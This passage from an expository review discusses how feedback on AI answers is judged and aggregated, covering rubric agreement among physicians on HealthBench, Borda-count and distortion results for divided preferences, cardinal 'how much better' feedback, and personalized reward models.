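Judges can assess whether a revision makes the changes requested in a critique. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI models revise their work after feedback. Two language models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, labelled revisions by whether they satisfied none, some or all of the requests in the feedback. They gave the same label to 80% of the 165 revisions that both assessed, with a kappa of 0.73. Kappa fell to 0.53 on a set of tasks that require reasoning with specialist knowledge.

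The kappa of 0.73 measures agreement between two models that read the same feedback. It doesn't show whether they would have criticised the original answer in the same way, and it doesn't measure agreement between humans. The researchers had also improved the instructions by studying where the two models disagreed in a trial round, which probably raised the kappa.

Another experiment by Yen and colleagues is more informative about flaws. They took the requirements that a model's first answer failed to meet and counted how many it met in its best later attempt. They pooled the results from five models, each tested on 30 specialist tasks.

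| Feedback after a failed attempt | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| None (a fresh attempt each time) | 36.5% |
| Only that the answer had failed | 34.4% |
| Critique from a model that hadn't seen the grading rubric | 36.8% |
| Critique from a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

Critiques written without the rubric helped no more than starting again. One likely explanation is that the critics found flaws other than the ones on the rubric. Critics who had seen the rubric could also reveal what the answer needed to contain, which may explain part of their advantage. Either way, competent critiques often missed what the rubric's writers cared about.

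### Rubrics as critiques fixed in advance

A rubric lists possible flaws and strengths before anyone sees the answer, and usually assigns points to each. The evaluator only has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion, not what to look for or how much it matters. This should raise agreement, because two of the four questions are settled beforehand and the verdict is calculated from the marks.

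A rubric can also specify the right reason for a verdict. In one task used by Yen and colleagues, a chatbot was acting as a strength coach for women, and a player on a men's netball team asked it for a training plan. The chatbot refused, as the rubric required, but gave the team as the reason instead of the user's gender, so it failed the criterion about the reason on all five attempts.

Evaluators can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied this with data from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of chatbots' medical advice. In the data, 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements, each on whether one response met one of 34 criteria. In most cases, two physicians independently judged the same response on the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

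Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement was therefore roughly 0.37. When one physician marked a criterion as not met, a second agreed only about half the time.

HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, which is probably compatible with a disagreement rate of 22.5%, even though it looks worse. Its score gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and on "not met", and the physicians agreed much less on "not met". Calculated from the overall figures, that score would be about 68%.

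Rubrics seem to limit differences in leniency. Differences in how readily physicians marked criteria as met explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Differences between the criteria explained another 15.8%, since responses meet some criteria more often than others. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

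Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to random inconsistency. This overstates the disagreement, because some of that variation comes from differences in quality between responses that both physicians recognised. For yes-or-no labels, the average variance within a case is half the rate at which two people disagree, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for around 62% of the variation, and the differences in quality account for roughly 20 points of the 81.8.

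Physicians also seem to have interpreted particular criteria differently. When the researchers allowed each physician's strictness to vary by criterion, this variation accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion. That would make differences in interpretation more than three times as important as differences in general leniency.

A separate medical evaluation found agreement of 0.43 between clinicians using graded scales. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast this with their 2.4%, but that figure measures differences in leniency, not agreement. The 0.37 is more comparable, and it gives no sign that yes-or-no criteria produce more agreement than scales. The two evaluations used different tasks, so this comparison is inconclusive.

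A score based on many criteria is steadier than any single mark. If two physicians used a rubric with 11 equally weighted criteria and disagreed on each one 22.5% of the time, in random directions, their totals would typically differ by one or two criteria, or about 14% of the available points.

### When physicians disagree about a criterion

Missing information seems to cause more disagreement than medical uncertainty. A separate group process had already labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation for 8,526 of the cases. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases when the only uncertainty was medical, and in 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

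Physicians disagreed least on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%) and most on those about asking for more context (30.0%). They may agree that medical knowledge is uncertain and that a good response should therefore say so. But to judge whether a chatbot should have asked another question, an evaluator has to imagine what the patient left out, much like the evaluators who didn't know who was asking about coffee.

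These labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and the wording of the criteria explains even less. Both could still be important, because with two physicians per case, the outcome is a single yes or no that depends heavily on chance. Even a factor that doubles the rate of disagreement explains little of the variation.

No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement is stable.

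### Writing and weighting the criteria

When people disagree about what makes an answer good, a rubric only moves the disagreement to those who write and weight the criteria. Suppose Priya and Tom each write a rubric for replies to the brother, using the same three criteria. Both give 5 points for refusing clearly and 4 for offering another kind of help, but Priya gives 3 points for including a reason, while Tom deducts 3. A reply's score is its total points divided by the positive points available.

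| Reply | Priya's rubric | Tom's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A: refusal only | 5/12 = 42% | 5/9 = 56% |
| B: refusal, reason and offer | 12/12 = 100% | 6/9 = 67% |
| D: refusal and long explanation | 8/12 = 67% | 2/9 = 22% |

Anyone can see which replies include a reason, so two evaluators using the same rubric would agree on every mark, giving a kappa of 1 whichever rubric they used. But D beats A on Priya's rubric and loses to A on Tom's. The published agreement figure would not show this, because the disagreement arose before the evaluators started work.

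Real rubrics involve many such decisions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice in Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion can be worth from −10 to +10 points. *ClinConsensus* uses exactly 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten. A single disputed mark can therefore decide whether a response gets any credit, while on HealthBench it would only change the total by that criterion's points.

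*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, argues that different items in HealthBench may reflect different personal standards because people chose and weighted the criteria without a transparent rationale. Its own rubrics are generated automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes the source of each criterion easier to check, but someone still has to choose the guidelines, and a guideline may not settle how much a brusque tone should count against correct advice.

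The physicians' judgements also cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well evaluators would agree on criteria written for a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-generated medical summaries, and 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were specific to one conversation. Evaluators may find these easier to mark, because a criterion can name an exact symptom or dose, but a different physician might not have included that criterion.

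To measure this kind of disagreement, at least two experts would need to write rubrics independently for the same conversation. Researchers could then score the same responses with each rubric and count how often the higher-scoring response changes. Having more evaluators apply a single rubric can't measure this, just as the moderate agreement between lawyers in JudgmentBench didn't show that their rubrics could identify the better work.

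## What each format reveals about a group whose members disagree

Suppose two large groups compare answer A, the bare refusal to the brother, with answer B, which adds a reason and an offer of help. Each person makes one choice, can't call a tie and stays anonymous. In the first group, everyone thinks the answers are equally good and picks at random. In the second, half the people always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. Both groups split about 50-50, so the developer can't tell them apart however many people take part.

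The developer would want to treat these groups differently, because either answer will satisfy the indifferent group, but a model that always gives the same answer will disappoint half of the divided group. Asking everyone to compare the answers again would tell the groups apart, because indifferent people repeat their choice only 50% of the time, while people with firm preferences always do. The table shows what other kinds of feedback would reveal.

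| Feedback from each person | Indifferent group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, no ties allowed | 50% choose A | 50% choose A |
| The same comparison twice | 50% repeat their choice | 100% repeat their choice |
| One comparison, ties allowed | Everyone calls a tie | 50% choose A, nobody calls a tie |
| A rating of each answer | Each person gives both answers the same score | Half score A higher, half score B higher |
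| One demonstration | Some resemble A, some resemble B | Some resemble A, some resemble B |
| A critique of each answer | Few complaints, or the same ones about both | Half object to A, half object to B |

Ratings distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one only if the developer knows which scores came from the same person. Suppose a divided group is evenly split between two answers, and each person gives the answer they prefer a 4 and the other a 2. Each answer then gets half 4s and half 2s. An indifferent group would produce the same scores if half its members were lenient and gave both answers a 4, while the rest were harsh and gave both a 2.

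A single demonstration from each person, like a single comparison, doesn't show whether that person has a firm preference or is indifferent. An indifferent person might write a bare refusal today and offer help tomorrow, while someone with a firm preference would write the same kind of reply both times. Critiques can reveal that the group is divided after one round, because people explain what they object to. But a critic who has to find faults may list some that she doesn't care about.

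Several judgements per person also show which individuals have firm preferences. Someone who picks at random has a 1 in 16 chance of making the same choice five times in a row. A mix of firm and indifferent people is harder to identify. If people repeat their choices 75% of the time, half of them may be indifferent and half firm, or everyone may choose their preferred answer about 85% of the time. If A and B are equally popular, three judgements per person can't distinguish these cases. With four, 56% of people would give the same answer every time in the first case and 53% in the second.

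If Tom picks the answer that gives no reason in ten different conversations, he probably has a stable taste, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the same question. But the developer can only see this pattern by recording who judged what. Xu and Jurgens note that few of the datasets that publish individual labels include any information about the people who gave them.

Companies that collect comparisons from ordinary users can't easily ask them to repeat a judgement. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then tracking how often the user picks the stronger model's answer. Someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time. But a rate of 60% is ambiguous. The user may read carefully and prefer the stronger model's answer on 60% of prompts, or that answer may always be better and the user may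 read carefully only 20% of the time and click at random otherwise (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6).

Cai and Li have experts label a few dozen examples to estimate how often an attentive user would prefer the stronger model. Their main analysis assumes that this rate is the same for everyone, so a careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the developer would discard her choices.

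### When some people care more than others

Repeating a comparison shows whether people have firm preferences, but firm preferences can still differ in strength. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. A wins the vote, but its average value, or utility, is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A model trained on all users' comparisons learns to mention the grant less, which makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

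Siththaranjan and colleagues call the student's income "hidden context" because it affects the feedback but isn't in the data the reward model receives. An evaluator's identity, mood or reading of the instructions can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a developer pools comparisons and fits a Bradley-Terry model, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

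The table illustrates this with three answers, A, B and C, where C is the boiler excuse from the previous section. The larger group dislikes reasons and ranks the answers A, B, C. The smaller group wants a reason and ranks them B, C, A. The table gives two sets of utilities that fit these rankings.

| Answer | Utility to the 60% and the 40%, if the 60% care more | Average | Utility to the 60% and the 40%, if the 40% care more | Average | Borda count |
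|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0 | 6.0 | 2 and 0 | 1.2 | 60% |
| B | 1 and 2 | 1.4 | 1 and 10 | 4.6 | 70% |
| C | 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. B loses to A but wins every comparison with C, so its average is (40 + 100)/2 = 70%, and the reward model scores it highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can miss an option that beats every other one head-to-head. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first. The winner between two answers can therefore depend on which other answers people saw.

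B is better on average if the 40% care more, and A is better if the 60% do. If people always choose the answer they value more, the comparisons are identical in both cases, so no training method could pick the better answer in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this limit in general. They also show that the Borda ranking can be wrong even when, in every pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher average utility. The example here meets that condition when the 60% care more.

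The Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer an answer because it uses only each answer's position in a person's ranking. If B is someone's favourite, it counts the same whether they value it at 10 or at 2. The reward model still ranks answers by average utility if people's views vary around the average in the same way for every answer, but not if some answers divide people more than others.

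Evaluators may also gain by lying. If the 60% falsely say that C is better than B, B's Borda count falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A comes first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive, but they don't think average utility is always the better guide, since serving whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Learning a range of scores

Their remedy is distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer, and

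P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

This resembles Thurstone's law, except that each answer has its own spread. A wide spread, unlike a single score, can explain why a divisive answer may win about half its comparisons against both good and poor answers.

The method can't distinguish the two groups described at the start of this section, because two answers with the same average score split 50-50 whatever their spreads. It also doesn't show whether a wide spread comes from differing values or from the answer being hard to judge.

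Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which some evaluators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. They hid these instructions from the reward model and measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between the answers. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected that information was missing. A second version, which allows score distributions of any shape, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The order is the same, but the levels differ so much that a single figure is a poor measure of how divided a dataset is.

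The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. The two distributional models preferred it more often when the researchers used their average scores (30.5% and 32.1%), but less often when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, at the 1st percentile (20.3% and 13.4%). Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66% with this scoring, against 68% for the ordinary model.

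Scoring each answer by the low end of its range gives a small group something close to a veto. This helps when the group objects to instructions for a crime, but it could also remove every blunt refusal to a brother because a few people find bluntness hurtful. The experiment mixed two instructions and didn't test disagreement between people given the same instructions.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

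Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly a model trained on comparisons can serve a divided group. They define distortion as

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility from the trained model

and take the worst case over all possible groups of users. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model in which β measures reliability. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 5.

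If each person makes one anonymous comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10.

The proof uses a group whose comparisons make it look indifferent. Suppose β is 5 and 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority choose the special answer 99% of the time, while the majority choose it 38% of the time because they only slightly prefer the others. It therefore wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 50% of its comparisons. All the other answers also split 50-50 with each other, so the data don't distinguish the special answer from the rest. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

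Distortion gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their inconsistency contains information about how much they care. A person with a mild preference sometimes chooses the answer they like less, while a person with a strong one almost never does. If one person repeated each comparison many times, and the Bradley-Terry model described her correctly, the developer could work out her utilities from how often she chose each answer.

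Two or more comparisons per person could also expose the minority in this example, since the same people would keep choosing the special answer. But the developer would need a method that takes into account which choices came from the same person, and standard RLHF doesn't.

When β is large, standard RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable minimum, and at most about β²/4. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that restriction the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β.

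Gölz and colleagues find that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum with or without the restriction. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. This protects against the worst outcomes but doesn't reveal how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If people always chose the answer they valued more, Nash learning would give everyone A in both versions of the three-answer example, because A wins every head-to-head comparison.

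### Asking people how much they care

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should ask directly how much better one answer is than another. They call such feedback cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Their argument is about trade-offs between prompts. If one version of a model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another has better style on two prompts, comparisons record two wins to one for the version with better style.

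The proof has the same structure as the three-answer example, with prompts in place of people. Two developers may agree about which answer is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. They would then collect identical comparisons, so no method that uses only those comparisons could choose the right model for both.

Repeated comparisons don't show how much a preference matters, because choice percentages stop rising once nearly everyone agrees. Almost everyone prefers a correct spelling to an obvious misspelling, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both comparisons come out near 100%, although the second matters far more.

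To measure how strongly evaluators preferred an answer, Whitfill and Slocum asked five of them how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Evaluators said that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one example, replacing a response that didn't answer the question with a complete answer had a value of 6.34. Replacing an accurate explanation with a more formal and informative one had a value of 0.13.

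In a small test, evaluators judged two models that differed on only three prompts and also said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected a model they liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons. The two methods chose different models in only 48 cases, in which training on the amounts met that standard 92% of the time, compared with 33% for training on comparisons.

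Training a chatbot on the real amounts produced smaller gains. It favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of new pairs, against 51.1% after ordinary training. When each pair was weighted by the amount people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on differences of style, with 55.6% against 66.7%, which would be expected if training had concentrated on more serious faults. An experiment in which another reward model simulated the feedback produced a larger gain, 50% more reward, but the simulated feedback had none of the noise in human answers.

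### Whether one person's 10 is another's 1

These results suggest that people can usefully report how much they care. They don't settle the case of the 60% and the 40%, because Whitfill and Slocum treat all the feedback as evidence of a single preference, the developer's. Adding up intensities across people requires a common unit, and there may not be one. Priya's 10 might reflect the same strength of feeling as Tom's 1. Subtracting each person's average removes differences in leniency but leaves the size of each person's unit unknown.

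Whitfill and Slocum divide each evaluator's amounts by that evaluator's standard deviation, so that everyone's amounts vary equally. In a divided group, this can decide whether A or B wins. If the 40% name amounts ten times as large as the 60% do on every prompt, dividing makes everyone's preference the same size, and A wins. If they do so only on prompts about loans to relatives, most of the difference remains, and B wins. Without the division, people who name large amounts would outweigh everyone else. The data can't show which rule is fair, because that depends on how much each person ought to count.

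Money is also a flawed measure because the students who most need to hear about Pell Grants can afford to pay the least for the information. People can also exaggerate if they know that larger amounts carry more weight. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying fixed budgets, which would limit exaggeration, but giving everyone the same budget assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by asking evaluators whether each answer is acceptable. Suppose the 60% would send either reply to the brother, while the 40% would refuse to send A. B is then acceptable to everyone even though A wins the vote, and the developer doesn't have to compare how strongly different people feel. People may still differ on what counts as acceptable, as lenient and harsh evaluators do.

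### Learning what each person wants

If a chatbot can give Priya one answer and Tom another, the developer doesn't have to weigh their preferences against each other. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced an influential way of learning individual preferences from comparisons. It works as follows:

1. One part of the model, the encoder, reads several of a person's past comparisons. It summarises them as a list of numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain each number is.
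2. The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and the person's list, then scores the answer for that person.
3. Training improves the predictions of each person's choices. It also keeps the lists close to a standard range, so that the model doesn't build an elaborate profile from a few noisy choices.

Nobody has to define the groups in advance, because people with similar tastes should end up with similar lists. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite a 10% to 25% improvement over existing approaches.

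*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that the method can fail without an obvious sign. When each person provides few comparisons and the reward model is powerful, the model may learn to ignore the lists and score answers the same way for everyone, as an ordinary reward model does. A developer who looked only at the lists might conclude that the users all wanted the same thing.

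They tested for this by reversing all of a user's choices. A working encoder should give the reversed user a very different list. On a simple dataset of simulated users who preferred different pets, the method worked with a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model but failed with an 8-billion-parameter version. On harder datasets with two or four types of user, such as those who value helpfulness or honesty, the types merged into a single cluster. Kim and Kim's remedy is to train the encoder to give each user and the reversed version of that user mirror-image lists. They report that this reduces the failure and improves predictions.

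Other recent methods change how the model describes a user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes a separate estimate from each comparison, then combines them, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, ten comparisons give a tenth of the variance of one, so the model can be cautious with a new user, who has made few comparisons. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) puts a written persona in the reward model's prompt. A user could read and correct this persona, which isn't possible with a list of numbers.

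People's inconsistency limits all these methods. If people make the same choice only 68% of the time, as in the small retest described earlier, even a perfect model of each person could predict at most 80% of their choices. A personal reward model will also treat a person's consistent misreading of the instructions as one of their values.

### Using groups the developer already knows

One comparison per person can be enough to serve different groups differently if the developer knows something about each user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for groups that overlap, such as coffee experts and people who work from home. The method learns one mix of answers for each group, then gives each user a blend of the mixes for all their groups. Training a separate model for every combination of memberships would spread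 the data too thinly, since ten groups can produce over 1,000 combinations.

The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person by assuming each person would choose the coffee they had rated higher, and measured the results with other people's ratings. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. For each method, they compared every group's average rating with the best that a single mix could achieve for that group. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group.

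| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated chatbot ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Group method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, ignoring groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, the worst-served group did better with no training than with either method that ignored groups. Those methods raised average satisfaction across the whole population but lowered it for several groups. In the chatbot study, training helped much more because two of the six answers were factually wrong and hardly anyone wanted them.

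The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at ratings they had set aside, so groups chosen without such a check might help less. Xu and Jurgens report that traits such as gender and politics are related to how people judge toxic language, but don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks. Tom's dislike of giving reasons may be unrelated to his age or sex. The distortion figures also average different people's ratings, which treats one person's points as worth the same as another's.

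### Combining formats

Each format leaves something out, so a developer might collect more than one, but there is little evidence about how well this works with real people. Jeon and colleagues succeeded in combining demonstrations with later comparisons, but only with simulated people. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled ratings and comparisons from real students, overall agreement didn't rise, and on the pairs without strong disagreement, Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

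That is a weak test of combining formats, because it treats a rating and a comparison as two measures of the same thing. Using each format for what it records best would be more promising. For example, a developer could use comparisons to rank the answers and ratings to determine whether each answer is acceptable. The table shows what a developer could learn from each format by keeping every person's judgements separate. Averaging the judgements first would hide the subgroups in every row.

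| Format | Ranking | Intensity | Acceptability | Reasons | Identity of subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Shows one answer the person favours, among those they could think of and write | Very little | Shows one acceptable answer, but not which others would do | Only by implication | Needs several per person, and a check that the differences aren't just wording or skill |
| Comparison | Yes, for the answers shown | Not from one choice; repeated choices or a "how much better?" question help | No, since both answers may be good or bad | No | Needs several per person, or known groups |
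| Rating | Yes, except where scores tie | Partly, because people use the scale differently | Yes, if the scale says which scores are acceptable | No | Needs each person's scores kept together |
| Critique | Only if the critic gives a verdict | Partly, through how strongly the critic objects | Often, if the critic says whether the answer would do | Yes, but critics leave some out | One round can suggest them; several per person can confirm them |
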